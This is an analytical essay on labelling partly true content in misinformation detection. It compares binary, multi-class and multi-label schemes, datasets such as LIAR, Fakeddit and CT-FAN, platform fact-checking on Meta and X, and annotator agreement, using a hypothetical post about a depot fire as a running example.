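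In a check on 200 of Grok's mixed answers, Perplexity could reach a verdict on the central claim in 167 cases and rated 100 of those claims accurate. Labelling all 167 of these mixed posts "false" would therefore contradict the main-claim rule in about 60% of cases, and labelling them all "true" would contradict it in about 40%.

### The strictest rule and long posts

The rule that one false claim makes a post false is simple, and it makes sense where any single error could do harm, as in instructions for taking a medicine. Its drawback is that it penalises length. Suppose an author gets each claim right with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that a post with ten claims is wholly true is

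$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

The rule would label 40% of this author's ten-claim posts false, and 64% of their 20-claim posts, even though 95% of the claims are true. It would label only 30% of posts false for a less careful author who is right 70% of the time but makes one claim per post, so that author would look more reliable than the careful one. Under the 75% rule, a ten-claim post fails only if at least three claims are false, which happens in about 1% of the careful author's ten-claim posts.

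It is unrealistic to assume that errors are independent. Someone who copies a whole story from a bad source will get several claims wrong together, so errors probably cluster in fewer posts. In the extreme case, where a post's claims are either all true or all false, 95% of the careful author's posts would be wholly true whatever their length. The figure for real authors is probably between 60% and 95%, but the strict rule will still tend to be harder on longer posts.

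### A wider critique of labels

La Barbera and colleagues raise further objections to binary labels, mostly drawn from other researchers' work. Readers often find that a true-or-false verdict doesn't match their own understanding, especially where facts change or need interpretation, and this may make them trust the system less. Checking a claim also requires context and background knowledge that a binary system leaves out. Finally, a label such as "fake" assigns blame, influences public opinion, and can be used to justify an intervention.

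That last objection matters especially for mixed posts. If a platform labels the whole Northgate post "false", some readers may wrongly conclude that there was no fire. The author also gets the same public rebuke as someone who made up the fire.

A more philosophical objection is less convincing here. La Barbera and colleagues argue that scientific and social knowledge rarely allows definitive judgements, because even established facts come out of consensus and dispute. This may be a good reason for caution about a new medical treatment, but it has little bearing on a number the hospital can check, such as whether it has nine or 14 patients.

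Most of these objections also apply to schemes with more than two labels. Like "false", the label "partly false" can go out of date, assigns blame and doesn't supply missing background. La Barbera and colleagues criticise "binary or categorical" labels together and would rather rank sources of information by relevance and reliability. They share the 2021 paper's dissatisfaction with two labels, but their argument gives little support to step 4.

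### The case for two labels

Defenders of binary labels can point out that many decisions about a post are binary. A platform removes a post or leaves it up, and a fact-checker opens an item or skips it. Anyone using a multi-class detector for these decisions still has to convert its output into a yes or a no.

This is true of each action, but different actions need different cut points. Meta's rules for countries outside the United States are a good example:

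| What Meta does | False or Altered | Partly False | Missing Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects advertisements with this content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shows posts to fewer people | Yes, dramatically fewer | Yes, to a lesser extent | Generally no |
| Restricts accounts that share it repeatedly | Yes | No | No |

A detector that merges Partly False with False would be adequate for advertisements if it also caught missing context, but it would penalise too many accounts. Training a separate binary detector for each action might work well, but the training data would have to keep the finer ratings so that each detector could have its own cut point. The fact that actions are yes-or-no is therefore a good reason to use binary output, but not to collect only binary labels.

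Removal, the most obviously binary action, often depends on a post's likely harm rather than its truth. According to Meta's *Our approach to misinformation*, the company removes misinformation only in limited cases, such as when it is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or could interfere with voting. A false casualty figure would normally stay up, and a more detailed truth scale wouldn't change that.

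I think the best defence of two labels, and the one that most weakens step 3, is that they can mean "needs correction" and "does not need correction" rather than "true" and "false". The extended Northgate post clearly needs correction, since readers should know about both the nine patients and the new fire station. We can label it that way without calling the fire false. Alsmadi and colleagues come close to this point when they note that some detectors are built to detect things other than falsehood. A clickbait detector, for example, checks whether a title is related to the content below it.

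Evidence from X suggests that people treat the two questions differently. *Fact-check?* reports that, among posts that Grok judged true but a public note called misleading, 37.4% of the notes did not dispute the central claim. These notes dealt with framing, context, outdated information or minor details, so Grok and the people who wrote them could both be right.

"Needs correction" still requires a threshold, because almost any long post contains some minor inaccuracy. It also puts a post with one wrong figure in the same class as one that invents an atrocity. That is fine if the detector sends posts to a human fact-checker, who will see the difference, but riskier if the platform shows the label to readers, who may well take it to mean "false".

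The third defence is that annotators apply two labels more consistently. Kappa rose on the Snopes-based scheme of 2022 when the team merged its labels into two, and *Fact-check?* seems to offer even stronger evidence. Two people sorted the same 100 answers from Grok into true, false, mixed and declined, and agreed on 84% of them (kappa 0.76). On the 72 answers that both had called either true or false, they agreed on 99% (kappa 0.97).

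The 99% agreement is less impressive than it looks because it excludes every answer that either coder found mixed or thought Grok had declined to give, and those were the hard ones. The percentages imply that the coders agreed on 13 of these 28 answers. If they had been forced to label all 28 true or false, and each had tossed a coin to decide, they would have agreed on about 14, bringing total agreement to 85%. With equal numbers of true and false labels, that gives a kappa of 0.70, which is lower than they reached with four categories. They would probably do better than chance, but there is no reason to expect agreement close to 99%.

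Merging labels can't create a disagreement between annotators who previously agreed, so raw agreement either stays the same or rises. Raw agreement would be perfect if there were only one label. Consistency still matters, because a detector can't learn a distinction that its annotators draw at random, but it has to be weighed against the information lost by merging.

### Ratings on Meta and X in late 2026

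The largest platforms have not settled on either approach. Meta still uses its six ratings outside the United States, but within the country it has replaced professional fact-checking with Community Notes, short explanations that users write and other users rate. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, a note appears on a post only if people who have disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful.

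In September 2026 Meta began testing this system in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, as a step towards replacing professional fact-checkers there too. It gave no date for the change, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, objected that notes are no adequate replacement and often rely on fact-checkers' work themselves. (The report comes from the news agency AFP, which is one of the fact-checkers Meta pays attention to under the existing programme.)

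Community Notes is still small for a platform of Meta's size. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, cites company figures of more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes after a year and a half in the United States. That is about one note for every 28 contributors.

According to X's instructions for developers, a note's author must classify the post as either "misinformed or potentially misleading" or "not misleading". An author who chooses the first must also add tags for the way the post misleads, so the note can record more detail than the binary classification.

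*Fact-check?* examined X's public code in August 2026 and found that it displays only notes that call a post misleading. Contributors had written 2,981 "not misleading" notes on the posts in the study, and X showed none of them. Readers therefore see either a "misleading" note or no note, and the absence of a note doesn't mean that a post is true. Only 7.0% of the posts Grok judged false had a visible note.

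Meta replaced its six labels with written notes, not with two labels. A note on the Northgate post could say that nine people are in hospital and that a bigger fire station opened across the road. This gives readers more information than "Partly False" does, and it needs no aggregation rule because each correction concerns one claim. But notes are much less useful as training data. A researcher who wants a label has to read the note and choose a class, or else record only that a note exists.

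### Why more classes may not help

Even if steps 1 to 3 are right for posts that mix true and false claims, and the defender's "needs correction" label is too crude, step 4 also assumes that a larger set of labels would describe those posts better and that annotators and detectors could use it. Alsmadi and colleagues report no experiment on either assumption.

A third label lets annotators avoid calling the Northgate post simply true or false, but they still need an aggregation rule. Three ordered classes also have two boundaries to argue about instead of one. If "mixed" begins at one false claim in ten, it will cover many careful posts. If it begins at four in ten, a post with three false claims in ten is again labeled "true".

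A middle class can also describe a post poorly. In *Facebook's content verification efforts still insufficient to fight false news*, Tom Phillips, the critic of Facebook's old "mixture" rating, gave the example of viral posts that listed vaccine side effects. The claims were technically true, but the posts didn't say how likely the side effects were. Because the posts contained no false claim, "mixture" was as hard to defend as "true".

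More specific classes would help with the vaccine posts, which fit Meta's current Missing Context rating quite well. The extended Northgate post is harder. Its casualty figure fits Partly False, which Meta illustrates with a misstated attendance figure for an event, and its sentence about the fire station fits Missing Context. A multi-class detector can assign only one of these labels, so it will leave out either the five patients who don't exist or the missing information about the new station.

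## What the extra classes stand for

A multi-class detector gives each item exactly one of three or more labels. Researchers use the term for at least four tasks, which differ in what the labels describe. Only the first task in the table has a partly true class between true and false.

| What the classes describe | Typical labels | Mixed content with a class of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of truth | true, partly true, false | Several claims, near misses |
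| State of knowledge | supported, refuted, not enough information | Unverified claims |
| Type of misinformation | satire, false context, manipulated content | False pairings, some misleading omissions |
| Stance towards another text | agree, disagree, discuss, unrelated | Some reported falsehoods |

News with opinion, the most specific example that Alsmadi and colleagues give, is missing from the last column.

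### Degrees of truth

Researchers commonly add classes because a news item can be partly real and partly fake, according to *A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Fake News Detection* (2018). In *Multi-Source Multi-Class Fake News Detection*, Karimi, Roy and colleagues (2018) likewise argue that fake news can contain true evidence and so can be fake to different degrees. The classes often come from PolitiFact. For example, *A Decision-Based Heterogenous Graph Attention Network for Multi-Class Fake News Detection* (2025) uses LIAR, a dataset of 12,836 short statements labeled with PolitiFact's six ratings.

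Labels that grade accuracy by degree suit posts with several claims and claims that are nearly correct, because both can be more or less accurate. A post that misleads by omission has no inaccuracy to grade, so these labels suit it badly.

The classes also have an order, which most detectors ignore. The 2018 survey notes that programs usually learn the labels as independent of one another. In the standard method, the program computes a score $z_k$ for each class $k$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

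$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The loss for an example is $-\ln p_c$, where $c$ is the correct class. Suppose a statement is Half True and two detectors each give that rating a probability of 0.2. One puts the remaining 0.8 on Mostly True, one step away, and the other puts it on Pants on Fire, three steps away. Both have a loss of 1.61, so training penalizes the two mistakes equally.

A method for ordinal classes can replace the single choice among six ratings with five yes-or-no questions about whether the statement should be rated at least False, at least Mostly False, and so on up to True. For a Half True statement, predicting Mostly True means one wrong answer, and predicting Pants on Fire means three.

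### States of knowledge

FEVER is a dataset of 185,445 claims to be checked against Wikipedia. nihaldsouza's *Exploring Methodologies in Fake News Detection* gives its labels as "supported", "refuted" and "not enough info". The third label describes the evidence, so it isn't a middle class between the other two. The claim that somebody started the Northgate fire on purpose would get "not enough info" today, and perhaps "supported" once the investigators report.

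The label also depends on which evidence the annotator may use. Wikipedia is unlikely to cover a fire at a local depot, so an annotator limited to Wikipedia would have to label the true claim that nine people are in hospital "not enough info". With the hospital's records, the annotator could label it "supported", but would have to label any wrong figure "refuted", however close. This scheme therefore handles near misses no better than two labels do.

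In some datasets, the labels cover both how true a claim is and whether there is enough evidence to judge it. In *Qword at CheckThat! 2021*, Utsha, Keya and colleagues describe a competition in which teams labelled the main claim of an article as true, partially true, false or "other", a class that includes claims without enough evidence. Only the first three classes can be ranked by degree of truth, so a researcher who puts "other" in the middle of the scale, or merges it with "partially true", confuses unverified claims with partly true ones.

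### Types of misinformation

A type scheme classifies items by what is wrong with them. The best-known list is Claire Wardle's from 2017, which has seven types. *Multimodal Misinformation Detection in a South African Social Media Environment* (De Jager, Marivate and Modupe, 2023) presents them in order of the creator's intent to deceive, from satire up to fabrication. An item's place in this order doesn't show how false it is, because a satirical story can be entirely invented, yet satire ranks below false context, where the image itself may be entirely genuine.

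In *r/Fakeddit*, Nakamura, Levy and Wang (2019) used five of the seven types to label more than a million posts from Reddit, a site of themed forums called subreddits. The table paraphrases Wardle's definitions and shows where the Fakeddit examples come from.

| Type | Definition | Source in Fakeddit |
|---|---|---|
| Satire or parody | Twists the meaning of something for humour | Four forums, including one for stories from *The Onion* |
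| False connection | Has a headline, picture or caption that does not support the content | Four forums, including one for misleading thumbnails |
| Misleading content | Uses information misleadingly to frame an issue or a person | Forums for propaganda posters, fake facts and clickbait |
| False context | Gives genuine content a false context | None |
| Imposter content | Impersonates a genuine source | Two forums of posts written by bots |
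| Manipulated content | Alters genuine information or images to deceive | Doctored photographs from a photo-editing forum |
| Fabricated content | Is wholly false, and meant to deceive and harm | None |

Types are more useful than degrees for a false pairing, because it fits "false connection" or "false context". The sentence about the closed fire station fits "misleading content" fairly well, at least if the writer wanted to blame the council. But "14 people are in hospital" has no obvious place in the list, because it isn't wholly invented and nobody has doctored a document or posed as the hospital. A type scheme needs another class for ordinary mistakes to cover near misses.

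Fakeddit has labels at three levels, so researchers can train detectors with two, three or six classes. The two-way labels are true and fake, and the six-way labels are true and the five types. The middle class of the three-way version contains fake items whose text is true, such as posts that quote a propaganda poster accurately. The two-way version counts these items as fake. The middle class therefore records which part of an item is false, and a partly true post with four true claims and one false one would not belong there.

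Nakamura and colleagues gave each of 22 subreddits a label at each level, and every post inherited its forum's labels. To check the quality, they removed posts with a score below 1, which suggests that other users disliked them or thought them off-topic, and read ten posts from each forum to see whether they matched its theme. Labeling by forum makes a very large dataset practical, but it also means that no post gets a mixed label unless its whole forum does. If someone posted a story with a wrong casualty figure to one of the forums for American news, the story would be labeled "true".

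Their best detector, which used both text and images, had almost the same accuracy with three classes as with two:

| Input | Two classes | Three classes | Six classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.864 | 0.858 | 0.768 |
| Text and image | 0.891 | 0.889 | 0.859 |

The classes follow the boundaries between forums, and a detector can learn the look of a scanned poster without learning anything about truth, so its results don't show that partly true content is easy to recognise. The error rates for individual types also suggest this. The combined detector misclassified only 3.3% of the manipulated images, which all came from one forum, but 32.8% of the satire and 55.7% of the bots' posts.

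Two of the researchers also labelled 150 of the items by hand using the six classes and reached a kappa of 0.54. They thought part of the difficulty was that some items fit more than one type.

Type labels are hard to transfer from one dataset to another. For example, Wardle's imposter content impersonates a real source, but in Fakeddit the same label means text written by bots trained on other subreddits. De Jager and colleagues wanted to combine Fakeddit with complaints from Real411, a South African service whose categories are misinformation, hate speech, incitement to violence and harassment. These categories don't match Wardle's types, and the team treated all five of Fakeddit's types as a single misinformation class, which made the combined data binary again.

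*Sequential Classification of Misinformation* (Toma and Huleihel, 2024) starts from the problem of partly true content, using the example of a platform that wants to separate "true", "partly-true" and "false" information. Its model allows any number of classes. After each repost, the detector updates the probability of each class from the profiles of the accounts involved, and it stops once one class is sufficiently more probable than the others. This lets a platform act before the post reaches everyone.

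But none of the datasets they tested it on has a partly true class. The three classes were true news, fake gossip and fake political news in the Twitter data, and true news, "false subjective news" and "false objective news" in the Weibo data. A language model had separated the two false Weibo classes by analysing the posts' sentiment. These distinctions may be useful. Toma and Huleihel point out that a false report about where *Titanic 3* will be filmed does little harm, so a platform might reasonably ignore it. But the classes separate false posts by topic or tone, rather than by how much of each post is true.

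On Weibo, the detector's accuracy, averaged over the stages of a post's spread, was 0.85 with two classes and 0.61 with three. Some of that drop is expected, because random guessing would be right half the time with two equal classes and a third of the time with three. The rest makes sense because the detector used four facts about each account, such as its age and number of followers, and not the text of the post. Knowing who shares a false post may not help much in telling whether it is written in a subjective tone.

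### Stance, and the evidence for multi-class labels

Alsmadi and colleagues cite two papers in support of multi-class labels. One is *Multiclass Fake News Detection using Ensemble Machine Learning* (2019), by Kaliyar and colleagues. It reports 86% accuracy on four classes with gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The paper presents this result as progress beyond treating fake news as a binary problem.

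The data come from the Fake News Challenge, a 2017 competition, and its four classes don't describe truth at all. Each item is a pair made up of a headline and the body of an article, and the label is the article's stance towards the headline. Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues (2018), in *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task*, illustrate the classes with the headline "Hundreds of Palestinians flee floods in Gaza as Israel opens dams":

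- **Agree:** an article reports that hundreds of people left their homes after Israeli authorities opened dams.
- **Discuss:** an article attributes this account to Palestinian officials and adds that Israel denies it.
- **Disagree:** an article leads with Israel's denial and its statement that southern Israel has no dams.
- **Unrelated:** an article is about Apple and complaints over "Hairgate".

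An article that agrees with a false headline is false too, so "agree" cannot mean "true". In the example, the article that disagrees with the headline also reports that flooding forced at least 80 families to leave. If Israel's statement is right, the headline is right about the flooding but wrong about its cause, and no stance label can record that mix.

A stance detector helps with reported falsehoods because it has separate classes for posts that repeat the councillor's figure of 14 patients, report it without taking sides, or debunk it. Someone still has to check whether the figure is correct.

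The 86% is also less impressive than it looks. According to the Fake News Challenge data page, 73.1% of the 49,972 training pairs are unrelated, 17.8% discuss, 7.4% agree and 1.7% disagree. The organisers made the unrelated pairs by randomly matching headlines with articles on other topics, so they are easy to spot, and the best systems in the competition had an F1 of about 0.99 on them. A program that recognised every unrelated pair and answered "discuss" to everything else would be right on 91% of the training pairs without identifying a single agreement or disagreement. Unless Kaliyar and colleagues tested on a very different mix of pairs, their detector did worse than this simple program would.

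The three remaining classes are difficult even for people. Hanselowski and colleagues had five people label 200 pairs. Agreement among the five, measured by a version of kappa for several annotators, was 0.69 with all four classes but only 0.22 without the unrelated pairs. For comparison, Utsha and colleagues reached an accuracy of 0.57 using a closely related boosting method on four classes that do concern truth.

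The second paper is *Multi-Label Fake News Detection using Multi-layered Supervised Learning*, by Rasool, Butt and colleagues (2019). "Multi-label" strictly means that an item can have several labels at once, but researchers often use it interchangeably with "multi-class", so the title is weak evidence of which one the paper means. For example, each statement in LIAR has exactly one of six ratings, yet Icard, Maine and colleagues (2024) call it a multi-label dataset in *A Multi-Label Dataset of French Fake News*, and so does *Multi Label Fake News Detection with Transformer*, a paper for a conference in October 2026.

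A classification experiment alone could not establish that multi-class labels suit mixed posts, whichever task Rasool and colleagues had in mind. Such an experiment takes the labels as given and measures how often a program reproduces them. A high score would show that the program can learn the classes, but not that an annotator labelling the Northgate post would find a class that fits it.

### Giving a post several labels

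Strictly multi-label schemes can label the extended Northgate post as both partly false and missing context, instead of having to choose one. *Deciding among Fake, Satirical, Objective and Legitimate news* (de Morais, Abonizio and colleagues, 2019) defines the difference formally. Let $L$ be the set of labels. A binary or multi-class detector picks one member of $L$, while a multi-label detector picks a subset $Y \subseteq L$.

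A simple version uses two axes with two values each. Banerjee and Ray, in *Diagnosis, Prevention, and Cure for Misinformation*, suggest possible axes by breaking the worst kind of deception into three factors: the speaker intends to spread a falsehood, the statement is literally false, and the listener will probably come to believe something untrue. They argue that half-truths and spin, which lack some of these factors, are more common and more dangerous than plain lies, but that empirical researchers have largely neglected them.

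A detector can rarely tell intent from the text, but the other two factors make a usable grid:

| | Readers get the right impression | Readers get a false impression |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate as worded** | "Nine people are in hospital." | "The council closed the Northgate fire station last year." |
| **Inaccurate as worded** | "Council to replace fire brigade with strongly worded letter" (if readers see the joke) | "14 people are in hospital." |

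The sentence about the fire station now has a cell of its own, and nobody has to call it half true.

A multi-class detector could use the four combinations of two yes-or-no axes as its classes, so the gain from labeling the two axes separately is mostly practical. Annotators answer two simpler questions, and the detector can learn each axis from every example. The gain grows with the number of labels, because $k$ yes-or-no labels have $2^k$ possible combinations, or 2,048 for 11 labels, and no dataset is likely to have enough examples of each combination to treat them as separate classes.

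De Morais and colleagues tested a two-axis scheme on Brazilian news, with one axis for fake or legitimate and the other for satirical or objective. An article can be both satirical and legitimate, because some sites report bizarre but true events in a joking tone. The multi-label detectors reached an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.71 for the multi-class ones.

That comparison favours using two axes, but with some reservations. A multi-label score often gives partial credit for getting one axis right, and if this one did, the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The team also took most of the texts in each category from a few sites chosen for their known purpose, so the detectors may have learned those sites' house styles. The objective and fake category, which matters most for misinformation, had only 58 texts.

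Icard and colleagues went further, applying 11 yes-or-no labels to 100 articles from French news sources that experts consider unreliable. Separate labels record whether an article contains a false fact, exaggerates a real one, expresses an opinion, or insinuates something. In the extended Northgate post, an annotator could use a different label for each of the false casualty figure, the hint about the fire station and the remark about the council. Annotators can also easily record news with opinion, which had no class in any of the single-label schemes.

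The annotators used the labels to make distinctions that a binary label would hide. Under the scheme, an article is "Fake News" if it contains at least one false or exaggerated fact. Annotators added the label "False Information" in 59% of their fake news judgements; the other 41% presumably rested on exaggeration. They also distinguished opinion from falsity. They marked 88% of the articles they found false as mainly subjective, but found false information in only 34% of those they called subjective. A detector that treats an opinionated tone as a sign of falsehood would therefore raise many false alarms on articles like these.

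Labelling in this much detail takes a lot of work. Eight annotators answering 11 questions about each of 100 articles make 8,800 judgements, enough to give 8,800 posts one binary label each. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that 100 articles are too few to train a classifier well. Agreement was not high either, with an average kappa of 0.47, even though the annotators had helped to write the definitions. They agreed most about whether an article reported any facts, a label that turned out to be uninformative, and least about insinuation, the label required for the sentence about the fire station.

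## How datasets label partly true content

Answering 11 questions about every article is too much work for most teams, so most researchers take their labels from fact-checkers' ratings. They then decide whether to keep the middle ratings, merge them or leave them out.

### LIAR and LIAR-New

LIAR, one of the most widely used datasets, keeps all six of PolitiFact's ratings. Its statements come from American politics between 2007 and 2016 and are usually a sentence or two long. In a typical example from 2014, Rick Scott, then governor of Florida, claimed that his state "ranks first in the nation for access to free prekindergarten". PolitiFact rated this Mostly True.

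The statements in LIAR are so short that they seldom need an aggregation rule. But the dataset does not record whether a Half True statement contains a wrong detail or leaves out an important one.

Many researchers also reduce LIAR's six ratings to two labels. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the common approach and mainly follows it. The paper also introduces a successor dataset, LIAR-New, built from statements PolitiFact checked between October 2021 and November 2022, plus a few from the end of September. Each of its 1,957 statements is available in English and French translation.

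| Rating | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pants on Fire | 359 | 18.3% |
| False | 1,067 | 54.5% |
| Mostly False | 237 | 12.1% |
| Half True | 147 | 7.5% |
| Mostly True | 99 | 5.1% |
| True | 48 | 2.5% |

To turn these into two labels, a researcher has to choose a cut point. Counting Half True as true instead of false doubles the share of true statements from 7.5% to 15.0%, because there are exactly as many Half True statements as Mostly True and True ones together. If the researcher drops the Half True statements, 8.1% of the rest are true.

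Suppose two detectors make no mistakes, but one counts Half True as true and the other counts it as false. They agree on 92.5% of the statements, but their kappa is only 0.63. If a researcher tests the first detector against the second one's labels, its precision on true statements is 0.50, and all of the apparent errors come from the choice of cut point.

Dropping the Half True statements avoids this problem, but it also removes the cases the detector is most likely to get wrong. The detector will still have to label such statements on a live feed.

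### The middle class in CT-FAN

CT-FAN consists of news articles and has a separate class for partly true content. It comes from CheckThat!, a series of shared tasks on fact-checking, and was the data for the four-class competition that Utsha and colleagues entered. *Overview of the CLEF-2021 CheckThat! Lab on Detecting Check-Worthy Claims* (Nakov, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers built the first version. They extended AMUSED, the procedure used for the FIRE tweets, and followed links from 11 fact-checking sites to the items those sites had checked. This time they filtered out every link to a social-media post and kept only articles.

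| Class | Training articles | Test articles |
|---|---|---|
| False | 465 (51.7%) | 111 (31.4%) |
| Partially false | 217 (24.1%) | 138 (39.0%) |
| True | 142 (15.8%) | 65 (18.4%) |
| Other | 76 (8.4%) | 40 (11.3%) |

"False" is the largest class in the training data, but "partially false" is the largest in the test data, so a detector that learns to favour the most common training class will predict "false" too often on the test data.

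The CheckThat! 2021 competition used four classes, and its definition of "partially false" is a problem because it is so broad. According to *NoFake at CheckThat! 2021* (Kumari, 2021), a paper by one of the competitors, an article is partially false if its main claim mixes true and false information, but the class also includes articles that fact-checkers rated "partially true", "mostly true", "miscaptioned" or "misleading".

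These verdicts describe very different faults. If a fact-checker rated "14 people are in hospital" mostly true because the fire was real, an article making that claim would be labelled partially false. An article that captioned a photograph of another fire "Northgate last night" would get the same label, although its only claim is entirely false. So would the sentence about the closed fire station if a fact-checker called it misleading, although it is accurate as worded. A detector trained on this class has to find something these articles have in common, which may be only that a fact-checker objected to them.

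The classes also overlap. CT-FAN calls an article true if the "primary elements" of its main claim are demonstrably true, and Snopes defines Mostly True in almost the same way. An article that Snopes rated Mostly True would therefore fit CT-FAN's definition of "true", but CT-FAN's list of verdicts puts it under "partially false". Pelrine and colleagues, who used the 2022 version of the dataset, found the class "other" so poorly defined that they recommend leaving it out.

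### Merging different scales

A researcher who combines verdicts from several fact-checkers has to fit them to one scale. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) mapped the verdicts on 61,514 claims in 30 languages to five labels. Half True became "Partly False/Misleading", a label whose name combines inaccuracy with misleading omission.

The largest survey of such data is by Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*. They collected 75 datasets with about 121 million items in total, and converted the labels of 45 of them to a common scheme:

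- **True** includes content that is mostly true.
- **False** includes content that is mostly false.
- **Mixed** is for claims that are partly true and partly false.
- **Unknown** is for claims that are unproven or unrelated, or that come with no information about their truth.

This scheme separates partly true claims from unverified ones, but it loses information, as Thibault and colleagues acknowledge, because a claim with one small error gets the same label as a claim with none.

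The size of the partly true class depends heavily on the labeling scheme. The table shows how four schemes label the statements in LIAR-New, assuming that Half True counts as "mixed" in Thibault and colleagues' scheme and that Pants on Fire counts as false in all four.

| Scheme | False | Partly true class | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels, Half True counted as true | 85.0% | none | 15.0% |
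| Two labels, Half True counted as false | 92.5% | none | 7.5% |
| Thibault and colleagues | 85.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| CT-FAN | 72.9% | 24.7% | 2.5% |

The partly true class has 147 statements under one scheme and 483 under another. To compare detectors' results on "partly true" content across datasets, readers need to know which ratings each dataset includes in that class.

### How little comes from ordinary users

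The argument for multi-class labels started from posts in which users add their own reflections to the news. LIAR and CT-FAN contain hardly any such posts, because LIAR consists of political statements and CT-FAN of articles.

PolitiFact checks claims from social media, but datasets of its fact-checks don't usually include the original post. According to *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), PolitiFact puts the statement it has checked in the title of its article, and Snopes has a separate section for the claim. A dataset built from these short versions omits whatever surrounded the claim. The Northgate post might become "Says 14 people are in hospital after a fire at the Northgate depot", with the label False. This version leaves out the opinion about the council and mentions the real fire only as background.

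The remaining claims still include opinions. Saju and colleagues had the language model GPT-3.5 classify their claims, and it labelled 60% as expressing a belief, evaluation or subjective interpretation. In a manual check of 50 claims, 48 of its labels were correct.

Thibault and colleagues include quite a few datasets of tweets in their survey. Some of these contain only the tweets' identification numbers, so anyone who wants the text has to download it from X. X's limits prevented Thibault and colleagues from doing this for seven datasets, which they had to exclude from one of their experiments.

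In *Rethinking Misinformation Detection*, a master's thesis at the University of Ottawa, Belanger (2026) argues that widely used social-media datasets contain a great deal of material from the mass media. Good results on that material can hide a detector's poor results on what users write themselves. The thesis draws on the communication scholar James Carey, who distinguished communication that transmits information from communication that maintains a community. Much of what people post serves to maintain a community, but a detector treats all of it as transmitting information.

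To test this, Belanger built a dataset of items about health, politics and war, each labelled as news-generated or user-generated. Several language models classified the items, some with example answers in their instructions and some without. Belanger then used statistical models to estimate how content type, subject, instructions and type of language model each affected the probability of a correct answer. The language models generally did better on news-generated content, though the gap varied with the subject and the training approach.

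The comparison suggests that results on LIAR or CT-FAN will overstate performance on posts like the Northgate one. It doesn't show why users' posts are harder to classify. Mixed content may be one reason, but slang, sarcasm and missing context could produce the same gap.

### Statements that nobody can assess as written

A statement may become unclear when a dataset separates it from its context. Pelrine and colleagues had three annotators check all of LIAR-New for this problem and resolve their disagreements.

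| Label | Meaning | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | The claim is clear, or the missing context doesn't make it difficult to evaluate | 927 (47.4%) |
| Hard | Important context is missing, but evaluating the claim might still be possible | 581 (29.7%) |
| Impossible | The missing context cannot be recovered, or there is no claim to evaluate | 449 (22.9%) |

Their example of an Impossible statement is "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can check without knowing which senator. Some older statements in LIAR have the same problem. When Pelrine and colleagues asked GPT-4 to score LIAR's test set for truthfulness, it gave no usable score for 69 of the 1,267 statements. One of the researchers read all 69 and judged them Impossible. Some were only headings, such as "On redistricting", and others depended on the speaker, such as "I said no to these big bank bailouts".

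The label Impossible means that a statement cannot be checked from the text in the dataset, in this case because the text does not name the senator. It differs from Half True, which describes how the original claim compares with the facts. Once the senator is identified, the claim may turn out to be entirely true or entirely false. PolitiFact knew who was speaking and when, so it could give the statement an ordinary rating.

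An unverified claim is different from a claim that is missing context. "Somebody started the Northgate fire on purpose" is clear but lacks evidence. "14 people are in hospital after the fire" is impossible to assess if a dataset drops the place and date, even though the hospital could quickly confirm or refute it. A single label for everything uncertain would hide whether a claim needs an investigation or only needs its context restored.

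The middle value on a truth scale can mean that a statement is partly true or that the rater can't tell. In one set of instructions Pelrine and colleagues tried, GPT-4 scored statements from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), so a score of 50 could mean half true. In another, it answered 0 for false, 1 for true and 0.5 if it was uncertain or lacked context.

Thibault and colleagues looked for the same problem in 29 datasets. Eight experts read 1,230 claims, about 42 from each dataset, and a language model read 8,700. They sorted the claims into those an AI system could assess from the text alone, those it could assess with a web search, and those it could not assess at all. All nine annotators found that at least half of the claims were impossible to assess without a search.

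Even with a search, most of the datasets, including LIAR and LIAR-New, failed the researchers' fairly generous standard that 75% of the claims should be assessable. Saju and colleagues used language models to remove unverifiable claims from their collection, following the definition from Pelrine and colleagues. The models removed about 23% of the 87,421 claims, almost the same as the share of Impossible statements in LIAR-New.

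If the text doesn't determine the label, a detector given only the text can score well only by learning to guess from wording or topic. The label may even contradict the text. Thibault and colleagues describe a statement in LIAR-New that PolitiFact rated false because it accompanied a fake video, although the statement doesn't mention the video and would be true on its own.

CT-FAN does better here, because an article contains much of its own context, but it failed another of the survey's tests. Thibault and colleagues trained a simple program on only the 40 most common words in each dataset, and on CT-FAN it could separate true articles from false ones much better than chance. LIAR and LIAR-New passed that test. So none of the three datasets has both texts that can be assessed and labels that are hard to guess from a few common words.

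### Whether fact-checkers agree on the middle ratings

A middle class is useful only if different people would put roughly the same claims in it. Claims that are technically accurate but misleading are hard to fit into simple categories, as Saju and colleagues note, citing Uscinski and Butler's 2013 critique of fact-checking. Michelle Amazeen defended fact-checking in *Revisiting the epistemology of fact-checking* (2015), where she found that different fact-checkers reached consistent verdicts on samples of political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 presidential elections.

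Chloe Lim reached a more pessimistic conclusion by comparing PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, which gives misleading statements from one to four "Pinocchios". A 2017 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), reported a kappa of 0.52 and "completely opposite" ratings for 14 of 70 shared statements.

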